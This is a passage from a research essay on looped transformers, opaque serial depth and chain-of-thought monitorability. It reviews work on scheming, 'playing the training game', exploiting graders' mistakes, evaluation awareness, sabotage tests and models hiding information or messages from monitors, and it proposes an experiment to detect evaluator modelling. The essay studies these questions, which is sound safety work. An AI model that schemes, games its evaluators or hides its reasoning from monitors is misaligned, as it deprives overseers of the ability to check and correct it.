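2. For the second, it multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
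3. For the output, it multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but most of them can happen at the same time.

Strictly speaking, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being vastly larger than the network. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could replace any network and make its reasoning look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from circuits they can write down. These are their bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at the longest text it accepts.

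| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, since developers make larger models wider as well as deeper.

Working out such a bound by hand takes hours, so the team also wrote a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds for these models are about 28% too high, because it follows the code as written and misses some shortcuts. Comparisons between different designs are even less reliable. The team used the program to suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. But Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran it on newer models and got a higher bound for a mixture-of-experts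 model with 26 billion parameters (21,235) than for a dense one with 31 billion (13,750). If the bounds for two designs differ by less than a factor of two, the difference may therefore come more from how the code is written than from how much reasoning each design allows.

### What three loops would add

Depth is roughly proportional to the number of layer applications, so a simple estimate is possible for looped models. If a share q of the layers runs r times instead of once,

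new depth ≈ old depth × (1 + q × (r − 1))

Running the middle third of the layers three times multiplies the depth by 1 + ⅓ × 2 = 5/3. For Gemma 3 1B, that would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 7,500, which is between the bounds for the ordinary 4B and 12B models. For the 27B model, the bound would rise from 11,662 to about 19,400. Running every layer three times would triple both original bounds. These estimates ignore the few operations outside the layers.

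A modest increase in depth can let a model work out much more, at least on problems that suit repeated doubling. According to the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experiments with rearrangements, going from 12 to 24 layers raises the longest sequence a network can handle from about 55 to about 310.

Still, the depth of an ordinary looped model has a limit that doesn't grow much with the length of the text, because after the last loop, information can return to the bottom of the network only through a written token. This limit holds as long as each loop reads only its own attention data from earlier tokens. Developers may prefer to share that data between loops to save memory, as Nanbeige's developers tried to do.

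Some forms of sharing would remove the limit. Suppose a model runs 22 layers twice, and the first loop at each new token can read what the second loop computed at the previous token. A hidden result can then pass through the layers, move to the next token and pass through the layers again, adding 22 layers to its path each time. After a thousand tokens, the path would be 22,000 layers long, although the model still runs only two loops per token. No such path exists if the second loop reuses data from the first. The number of loops alone therefore doesn't determine how much hidden serial computation a design permits.

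### Latent thoughts and text diffusion

Other changes to the ordinary transformer can add far more depth than a few loops do. The table omits logarithmic factors and assumes that nobody can read the internal states.

| Design | Opaque depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | layers |
| Looped transformer | layer applications per token |
| Classic recurrent network | layers + tokens |
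| Latent chain of thought | layers × latent thoughts |
| Text diffusion | layers × revisions |
| Lasting memory that stores activations | no limit |

Each latent thought adds the depth of a whole forward pass. With a thousand latent thoughts, the bound for Gemma 3 1B would be about 4.5 million, compared with 7,500 for the looped version above.

A model that writes a token at every step can still build up a deep hidden path. In the *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, the decoder's final state also carries over to the next token, so an eight-layer decoder has a hidden path of 8,000 layers after a thousand tokens. This depth follows from the design, and its author says that gains in reasoning have yet to be established.

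Text diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, starts from random tokens and makes up to 48 revisions. Between revisions it passes on the current draft, along with a vector for each position that people can't read. The vector is a mixture of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

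If these mixtures count as unreadable, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the original Gemma model. If they count as readable, the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times the original. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is about three times too large for typical use.)

To test whether the mixtures carry anything beyond a few candidate words, the team limited each one to its eight most probable tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on coding, math and science benchmarks. With a probability cutoff, most of the tokens that were kept were guesses at the word that finally appeared in that position or a nearby one. The top eight included many tokens that made no sense, because once the model is nearly certain of a word, the other seven are arbitrary.

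Engels and colleagues also gave DiffusionGemma a set of monitorability tests, in which a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and tries to infer something about its behavior, such as whether the experimenters added a hint to the prompt. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. They warn that this result depends on details of the model. The mixing step pulls the vectors towards those of real words. A model without that step, or one trained with much more reinforcement learning, could have states that are harder to read.

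### Which states count as readable

The choice between 28.6 and 1.1 depends on what people can understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge this. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The other is to consider what training optimized the state for, since a model that learned to imitate human text will probably use words in roughly their human sense.

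Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the question about training into a fixed rule. The team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In their version, called NLS depth, a point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
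2. Developers have not added outputs that lack a human meaning, such as hidden states, newly invented tokens or blends of several tokens.
3. Developers have not changed the model so that its tokens encode some other kind of data, such as its own activations written out as words.
4. Training does not send gradients back through that point.

The last condition concerns how finely training can adjust a message. When an ordinary model picks a token, the gradient stops there. If the gradient could pass through, training could make tiny changes to the output that help later computation but mean nothing to a reader.

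Hidden states between loops fail this test no matter how well researchers learn to decode them, so every loop adds to NLS depth. The mixtures in DiffusionGemma would probably fail too, even though Engels and colleagues found them mostly readable, because the second condition excludes blends of tokens.

Reinforcement learning, training on another model's outputs and penalties for long reasoning don't affect the count, even if they leave the chain of thought illegible. A model with low NLS depth may therefore still write misleading or unreadable text. Leaving these factors out lets developers calculate the figure before training starts, when they can still choose a different design. Sheffield and colleagues recommend it as a complement to direct tests of monitorability. They note that a shallow model trained on a deep one's outputs might get around it by picking up skills it couldn't have learned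 alone, such as hiding messages in its text.

Their numbers can't be compared with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A gate in their circuits can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. By this standard, the example network above has a depth of 1 instead of 9, because a single gate can turn its one input into its one output.

Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues find that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in computational depth.

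### How much models can do without writing

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit set by a model's design, and the model may use little of it. To measure what models can do without written reasoning, researchers ask them questions and require an immediate answer. The no-CoT time horizon expresses the result as the time people take to answer such questions. If a model answers 80% of the questions that take people ten seconds, 50% of those that take 30 seconds and 20% of those that take two minutes, its horizon at a 50% success rate is 30 seconds.

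Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a question's difficulty in two ways. The first is the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. The team already had these times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest after seeing examples of human times. The second measure is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needs to get the question right in eight attempts. The team dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, and reported that models answering without written reasoning rarely solve them.

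Neither measure counts serial steps. A person may spend 30 seconds on a question because it requires a long chain of inferences, or because it requires looking up and comparing many things, which a transformer can do in parallel. A model may also remember an answer that a person has to work out. So a longer horizon shows that a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, but some of the gain may come from better memory or more parallel work.

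Deeper models tend to have longer horizons. In one rough extrapolation, each doubling of the horizon comes with about 1.3 times as many layers. Developers usually also give deeper models more parameters and more training data, so the added layers may not explain the whole increase. A repeated layer may also lengthen the horizon less than a separate one would.

Horizons also rise as models get better at predicting text. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly correlates with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. This is plausible because predicting the next word of a solution often requires working out part of the solution. If that is right, almost any improvement in pretraining will also increase unwritten reasoning, with or without loops.

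Looped models may depart from this trend, since the ones Saunshi and colleagues trained reasoned better than expected from their perplexity. If that also holds for larger models, estimates based on perplexity would be too low for how much reasoning a looped model can do without writing it out.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. It also examines their effect on controllability, which is how well a model can shape what its chain of thought contains. A model with high controllability could leave a plan out of its chain of thought, and a model that reasons well without one wouldn't need to write the plan down.

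The study found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Architecture is therefore one of several factors that may make models harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from its tests of unreleased frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

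A longer horizon matters because monitoring works best on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to stress tests in which language models struggled to complete a task that required chain of thought while also hiding something from a monitor. This protection no longer applies once a model can do the task in a single forward pass.

### Inkling 2 Mini

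The most direct evidence on looping comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (November 20, 2026). Inkling 2 Mini is an open-weight mixture-of-experts language model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. It has 26.4 billion parameters and fits in about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a laptop. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it completed 48.2% of tasks, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

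The company says the model uses 3.4 billion parameters per token, or 5.4 billion counting repeated use. The two extra passes account for the 2 billion difference, so the looped part contains about 1 billion of the 3.4 billion. If depth is spread across the model in the same way as these parameters, looping multiplies its opaque serial depth by about 5.4/3.4, or 1.6.

To study the effects of looping, the company also trained and released a research model that can run with different numbers of loops. This allows a cleaner comparison than two separately trained models would, because the parameters and training data stay the same when the number of loops changes.

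The research model had a no-CoT time horizon of 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers and 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, which is unusual for a language model trained with at most five. Whoever runs such a model could therefore increase its unwritten reasoning by adding loops, without retraining it.

The gains depended on the task. More loops helped on GraphWalks, where the model searches a graph described in a long prompt, and on MRCR, which tests whether it can find the right item among similar ones in a long text. They did not help on four tests of factual knowledge, two of which use images. Saunshi et al. and Zhu et al. found the same pattern in smaller models.

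The model's chains of thought became shorter as the number of loops increased, but they stayed legible. A legible chain can still leave out the step that matters to a monitor. In an earlier set of evaluations, OpenAI found that monitorability improves as models think for longer and write longer chains of thought, and that monitors that see only actions and final outputs do much worse than those that read the reasoning. Shorter chains could therefore make a looped model somewhat harder to monitor. The same would be true of other ways to make a model more capable per token. Raschka notes that a larger model without loops would also need to write less.

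Thinking Machines Lab also tested the research model for agentic sabotage, meaning whether a model working on a task can or will do something harmful on the side. Its results did not trend upwards with more loops. This is mildly reassuring, but the model is small, and with a horizon of 37 seconds it has little room to plan anything elaborate without writing. It may be too weak to sabotage much at any number of loops, in which case the tests couldn't show an effect of looping.

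The comparison between one loop and three may also overstate what looping adds. The research model learned to spread its work over several loops, so stopping it after one may leave the work unfinished. A model trained to use a single pass might have a horizon longer than 16 seconds. Viakhirev and colleagues had a related problem when they compared looped and unlooped models at the same number of test loops. Three passes also use more computation than one, and a developer could have used that computation for a larger unlooped model with a longer horizon. These results all come from one small model and from the company that built it, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and undergo much more reinforcement learning.

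### Reading the states between loops

If people could read the hidden state after every loop, looping would not increase opaque serial depth. In the version of Gemma 3 1B that runs its middle third three times, the longest hidden path would then pass through the opening third and one loop, or two thirds of the original layers. Its depth would be about 3,000, lower than the ordinary model's 4,490.

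The simplest way to read a state is to pass it straight to the model's last layers and see which token they predict. This should work well for models such as Huginn, which learned to make a prediction after any number of loops. It may not work for a model that always runs the same number of loops, because its last layers were never trained to predict from intermediate states.

Reading a loop yields a prediction, which may reveal little about how the model reached it. In the looped OLMo model of Chen, Elsdon and Goksen, extra loops rarely changed the most likely next token, so someone reading all four loops would usually see the same token each time. Kohli and colleagues had more success with multi-hop questions, where the name of the intermediate person appeared before the answer did. But their model was small and trained only on such questions, and they knew which name to look for.

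A network may also make no later use of a readable value. For example, one network in *Beyond the Training Horizon* could hardly use the intermediate names that were readable inside it. Conversely, a network can use a value that this method fails to find.

*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) examines whether looping narrows the gap between a language model's internal representations and its output. In the looped model it studied, the representations got worse over the loops, and the model did not track them continuously from one loop to the next. The paper is preliminary and attributes these problems to current training methods rather than to looped models in general. If the problems are common, though, the state after a late loop would be a poor record of the information the model represented earlier.

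A stricter test, suggested by the DiffusionGemma experiment, would be to replace the state between loops with a few tokens and check whether the model still works. If it does, those tokens contain everything the later loops need. A looped model like Huginn would probably do worse on this test than DiffusionGemma did, because DiffusionGemma's vectors are built as mixtures of word vectors, while nothing ties Huginn's hidden state to particular words.

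Even a perfect reading of every hidden state would give only a series of snapshots, without explaining how the model gets from one to the next. Engels and colleagues distinguish between understanding the snapshots and understanding that process. A written chain of thought often supplies both, because models learn from human writing, in which people explain their steps.

### One shared block or many separate layers

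Understanding the process means studying the weights, which weight tying could make easier. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model with 32 layers looped twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 separate layers, because effective depth matters much more than how the layers are arranged. Its author guesses that the looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, since tied weights restrict what it can compute.

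This argument compares models of equal depth. But a developer who loops a 32-layer model gives it more hidden computation, so looping can make the model harder to monitor even if the argument is right.

Tied weights also give researchers fewer parameters to analyze, and an explanation of one loop may apply to all of them. The best example is the Sokoban agent, in which Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that extend a route by one square. Because the agent uses the same weights on every pass, this finding explained how it builds routes of any length. In a network with separate layers, they would have had to find a similar mechanism in each layer and check that it did the same job.

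But the same weights can do different jobs in different loops, because what a layer does depends on the state it receives. An attention head might collect information from the prompt in the first loop and compare candidate answers in the third. Researchers would then have to describe each part once for every loop, and a single block would have to contain all the functions that a deeper network could spread over many layers. This crowding may explain why swapping two layers damaged Kapl and colleagues' fully looped model so much. Models like Inkling 2 Mini, which loop only their middle layers, may avoid some of this.

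## Does more serial computation make a model likelier to model its evaluators?

More serial computation could help a model predict how its evaluators will judge an answer, but it could also help the model do the task properly. Which one a network learns depends on where its evaluators make mistakes, what information it has about them, and whether training penalizes extra parameters or extra time.

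Evaluator modelling means representing who or what grades an output and predicting the verdict. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that runs automatic tests. The argument that looping encourages this has four premises:

1. Tied weights make iterative search cheap to represent, because the network stores each step only once.
2. More serial steps allow a longer inference before each output, including an inference about the grader.
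3. Training rewards what graders approve, so predicting the grader can score at least as well as doing the task.
4. When both strategies score equally well, inductive bias settles which one the network learns.

### Why training might produce a search

The theory behind the first premise comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. Useful behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a person did the searching when designing it.

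One reason to expect learned optimizers is compression. Suppose a network trains on a single, very long maze. It could store every turn or a general method for finding a path. If the maze is long enough, the method takes less space. A training process that favors short descriptions might then produce a network that can solve any maze, although it trained on only one.

Another reason is variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the N situations:

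power per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, which raises the total only from 500 to 500.5, so the search is hardly worth building. With 60 situations, the best x is 30, which nearly doubles the total, from 16.7 to 31.7. Looping would matter here if it made a search easier to build, lowering f(x). With ten situations, cutting f(x) to a quarter raises the best x from 5 to 20. Hubinger and colleagues present the formula as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and nobody knows what f is for a real network.

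They also list features of a network that might favor learned optimizers. Recurrent networks can carry out a wider range of computations and return to intermediate results, which gives a search more time. Weight sharing pushes training towards simple solutions, which may include search. Their example is recurrence across time steps, but the same reasons apply to recurrence over depth. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search may bring no benefit until most of it is in place.

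### What a loop saves

Programmers can write a search compactly because their languages have loops. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, points out that most neural networks don't, so they have to store each round of a search separately, and gradient descent would have to build nearly the same machinery in many places. A transformer does apply each weight to every token, but in parallel, so one application can't build on the result of another. The essay makes an exception for architectures with loops, which it describes as somewhat more worrying.

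A made-up example shows how much a loop could save. Suppose one step of a search takes 1 million parameters, each problem needs 32 steps, and memorizing the answer to one case takes 1,000 parameters. A network that has to handle 10,000 cases has these options:

| Solution | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Memorize every case | 10 million |
| Search with separate layers | 32 million |
| Search with a loop | 1 million |

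If training always picked the smallest solution, a looped network and one with separate layers would both memorize when there are fewer than 1,000 cases and both search when there are more than 32,000. Tying the weights would change the outcome only between those numbers, where the looped network would search and the one with separate layers would memorize.

Whether memorizing takes fewer parameters than searching also depends on the length of the answers. At the 2 bits per parameter that Zhu and colleagues measured, 1,000 parameters hold about 2,000 bits, enough for a few sentences of text. If each answer took only 20 bits, all 10,000 answers would fit into 100,000 parameters, and memorizing would take fewer parameters than even the looped search.

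Real training doesn't select solutions by parameter count. Developers set the network's size in advance, so a solution gains no direct advantage from leaving some parameters unused. The network can also learn rules of thumb that each cover many cases, or combine all of these methods. And the example leaves out running time. Both searches take 32 steps, while recalling a memorized answer may take one.

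People disagree about whether training prefers compact programs at all. Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that the bias towards simplicity still matters in very large models. Among models that fit their training data perfectly, larger ones can generalize better, which Hubinger took as a sign that they find simpler solutions. John Maxwell replied that "simple" has two meanings in this debate. It can mean that a function is smooth, so its output changes gradually, or that it has a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, while a long, gently wandering line can be smooth but hard to describe briefly. So even if training prefers smooth functions, that isn't evidence that it prefers compact programs such as searches. Maxwell was less confident that this objection applied to recurrent networks.

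*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes a different objection, that a search evaluating many candidates takes up steps and memory that the network could have used for better rules of thumb. The essay compares gradient descent with a human programmer, who likes short programs because they are easy to write and can usually let them run for longer. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 serial steps. The essay allows that networks may still learn to search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

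Looping weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Running a 50-layer network twice gives it 100 serial steps but no more room for stored rules, so it has more steps per parameter. Searches also tend to be recursive, because solving a problem often means solving smaller problems of the same kind. John Wentworth gave this as a further reason to expect learned search, and a network that reuses its weights is better suited to recursion.

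The networks that researchers have examined don't fit either theory neatly. The recurrent Sokoban agents learned to compare routes. Bansal and colleagues' looped network trained on random mazes, where the essay expects search, but it apparently learned something close to filling in dead ends, a method that doesn't compare alternatives. Networks without loops learned to look ahead in both Sokoban and chess.

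Research on in-context learning also complicates the claim that ordinary networks can't easily represent iteration, because small transformers can learn something like steps of gradient descent. The essay on Yudkowsky's analogy was set aside after its writer found this result, which he or she later judged too narrow to refute the argument. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggests that attention is already close to a step of gradient descent, so each layer has little left to learn. Tied weights are therefore one way to get an iterative procedure, but they aren't required.

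### What the extra steps could do

Predicting how a grader will judge an answer can take several steps of reasoning. A model with a programming task might infer that a program will test its code, that the tests probably cover only small inputs, that they won't measure speed on large ones, and that a slow solution will pass. Each inference depends on the one before, so a model that has to make them without writing them down needs enough serial depth.

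Modeling an evaluator also requires facts about how people test code, and looping doesn't add facts. In experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, looped models memorized less than models with the same effective depth and separate layers, but were comparatively good at using information in the prompt. A looped model might therefore store less information about graders in general but make better use of a scoring guide or test file in its prompt.

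A model can also use the same steps for the intended task. When a grader is accurate, predicting its verdict usually requires finding the right answer. For example, a model has to multiply 17 by 23 to predict whether a calculator will accept 391 as the product, and representing the calculator as well only adds work. Modelling the evaluator helps when its verdict differs from the truth or is easier to predict than the task is to do.

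In the second case, more serial computation could make a model less likely to model its evaluators. A model too shallow to solve a problem may learn which wrong answers tend to pass, while a deeper one could solve it. But depth doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts, since extra layers alone didn't remove the one that Ye and colleagues' networks had learned for graph problems.

A model can also reason at length about its grader without loops, by writing its reasoning out. A 30-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of computation about 30,000 layers long. Running its middle third three times would add 20 layers per token. If models failed to predict their graders only because they lacked serial steps, written reasoning would already have removed most of the obstacle. Loops make more difference to what a model can infer without writing it down.

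Hubinger and colleagues suggest that influence may also run the other way, with modelling people leading a network to learn search. People often choose between options by considering where each would lead, so a network that predicts people well may need a mechanism for comparing them. It could then use that mechanism to choose its own outputs. This would apply to any model that learns from human text, with or without loops.

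### When approval and truth come apart

The clearest case for the third premise is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if the system carries out a given plan. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened.

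Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is still there.

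If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters have the same training error. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has lower training error because it reproduces them, so training would favor it. For example, if people answer 1,000 training questions and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 980 of their labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

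Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), applies similar reasoning to a general-purpose model that learns from human feedback on many tasks. People make systematic errors of judgment, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. A model that understands how its training works and can plan creatively would come under pressure to "play the training game", which means looking safe and helpful to its evaluators but going against their intentions whenever this raises its reward.

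Cotra's scenario assumes, as a starting point rather than a forecast, that a company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover. The scenario depends on the model's planning ability and its knowledge of people and of its own training, which could come from any architecture, recurrent or not.

Aiming for approval can also lead to good results. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. This person may still recognize a good next step when someone else proposes it. A model that seeks approval for each step would then have reason to propose steps that lead to the goal. Seeking approval is most dangerous in tasks where people can't tell good steps from bad ones.

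Carlsmith also separates seeking reward from scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power for itself or other AIs later. To scheme, a model must understand its situation, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and conclude that performing well in training will advance them. A model can predict its graders without having such goals, and adding a loop does not give it them.

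Playing along with training might not even protect a schemer's goals. Carlsmith compares the schemer to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions to give away, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to improve the stacking. The altruist might come out caring a great deal about bricks. A model that expected training to change its goals in a similar way would have less reason to scheme, however many serial steps it had to plan.

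### Which solution would training prefer?

Tied weights could matter most for the fourth premise. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity to rule out the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people interpret the world. The direct translator only needs a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But that mapping can be complex too. If the predictor represented a room as a collection of atoms, the translator would need an elaborate rule just to count the people in it.

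We can extend the earlier example to show what looping would change. Suppose that knowledge about the grader takes 5 million parameters, and that working out the grader's verdict takes 32 steps of 1 million parameters each. The table compares modeling the grader with two honest alternatives. One translates what the network already knows in a single step, using 10 million parameters. The other has to solve the task with its own 32-step search.

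| Solution | Separate layers | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Translate existing knowledge | 10 million | 10 million |
| Solve the task by search | 32 million | 1 million |
| Predict the grader | 37 million | 6 million |

When the alternative is translation, looping makes predicting the grader the smaller solution instead of the larger one, because predicting the grader involves a lot of repeated work and translation involves none. When the alternative is search, looping saves 31 million parameters for both solutions, so predicting the grader still takes 5 million more. Tied weights therefore favor whichever solution repeats the same step more often, whether or not it models the evaluator, and for a difficult task that may well be the honest solution.

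Hubinger and colleagues expect a description-length penalty to favor learned optimizers and a running-time penalty to disfavor them, because search does work at run time that training could have done in advance. Christiano and colleagues hope a time penalty might also favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to run inference through the human's model of the world to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed.

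Christiano and colleagues also give counterexamples. If the predictor uses 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to consult a great many to answer even simple questions. The human's reasoning might be quick to imitate, at least on the questions that come up in training. They still find this approach more hopeful than penalizing complexity, because a carefully chosen dataset might give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

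Some adaptive-depth networks already have a time penalty. In Graves's method, the ponder cost rises with every step. If the penalty τ is 0.01, a 32-step solution adds about 0.31 to the training objective compared with a one-step solution, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that. There is no such incentive to use fewer steps in a network that always runs 32 loops, or in the first stage of training for Ouro's exit gate.

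Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to reason about why it should play along and check whether the time has come to stop. A model that simply pursues the task can skip this reasoning and doesn't have to think about its training. Carlsmith expects this difference to matter most when a model has little slack, meaning spare capacity that it can waste without losing reward. If a network always runs 32 loops and a question needs only five, the other 27 are slack. Penalizing each loop would push the network to stop after the fifth. By this reasoning, a fixed number of loops leaves more room for thinking about evaluators than adaptive depth with a penalty for each loop.

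The size of the effect is uncertain. Carlsmith thinks the differences in simplicity between a schemer's goals and other goals may be small, and a small time penalty can't outweigh a large reward for exploiting a grader's mistakes. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee honesty. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a learned optimizer. But readers of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* point to Hubinger's later argument that if search is ever the most efficient solution to a task, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

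### Signs that models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is the related ability to recognize that a situation may be a test. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

A model might recognize that it is being tested from a few surface cues, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave, without a long inference. To model its evaluators, it would also need to predict what they want to see, which would take further steps, and it might not act on the prediction.

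Such remarks are also weak evidence about the effect of loops, because developers of frontier models seldom publish their architectures in detail. Model size, training data and reinforcement learning could all affect how readily a model recognizes a test. Thinking Machines Lab varied the number of loops within one model and saw no upward trend in sabotage, but a model can predict its graders without sabotaging anything.

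### A test at equal depth

To find out whether tied weights matter, researchers would have to compare looped and unlooped networks on a task where the truth and the grader's belief can differ. Saunshi and colleagues and Kapl and colleagues compared networks matched for effective depth, but they measured reasoning and memory, so their results don't answer this question.

A suitable task could be a story in which people move an item between boxes while a judge watches. The model must report where the item ends up, and the judge grades the answer. In training, the judge sees every move that matters, so the true location and the judge's belief always agree. In the test, someone moves the item while the judge is out of the room. A model that learned to track the item will give its real location, and one that learned to predict the judge will give the box where the judge last saw it.

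The researchers would train several kinds of network on the same stories:

- 24 separate layers
- six layers looped four times
- 24 layers grown by copying, which can differ by the end of training
- six layers without loops

The main measure would be how often each network gives the judge's answer when that answer is wrong. The first two networks have the same effective depth, so a difference between them would point to tied weights as the cause. If the grown network behaved like the looped one, the cause would more likely be a repeated procedure than exact weight tying. If all three deeper networks differed from the six-layer one in the same way, depth would be the better explanation.

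A network might give the true location only because it can't work out what the judge believes. To check this, the researchers would also train every network to answer a question about the judge's belief, including in stories where the judge misses a move. They would then compare only networks that can answer both questions equally well. Each setup would need many training runs, since Kuo and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same method.

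The researchers could then change the conditions one at a time. They could let the judge miss a move in 1% or 5% of the main training stories and grade according to its mistaken belief. This would show how much reward for copying the judge's errors is needed to change each network's behavior. They could also have the judge learn of some moves through a chain of other people, which would add serial steps to the prediction without making the item harder to track. If loops matter because they allow longer inferences, the looped network should be able to track the judge's beliefs through longer chains than the six-layer network can. If the theory about time penalties is right, penalizing each loop should make the looped network less likely to track the judge's beliefs.

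The researchers should also look inside the networks, because two networks can give the same answer for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one approach. A human simulator has to contain a description of how the human reasons, so its internal states should help a second network predict what the human will believe. Here, the second network would try to predict the judge's belief from the states that the first network produces while answering the main question. The researchers could then alter the part of those states that records whether the judge was watching. If the reported location changed, the first network was using its model of the judge to choose its answer.

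## How should these findings bear on the choice of architecture?

Developers have to choose architectures before anyone has settled how looping affects oversight. The most prominent case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. The report started a public argument about whether companies should build such models.

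### What is known about Astra

The claim that Astra loops comes from an anonymous source. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a post that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred to the same post when asked for more detail. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. These statements confirm Astra's rough depth, but not that it loops, how many loops it runs or which layers repeat.

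A depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's allows quite different designs. Suppose Astra's layers, run once, have half the depth of GPT-4. Running all of them four times would give twice GPT-4's depth. If only a third of the layers repeated, they could run ten times for the same total depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops.

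OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closed, though it remained in a few tests. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

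Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon on competition math without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

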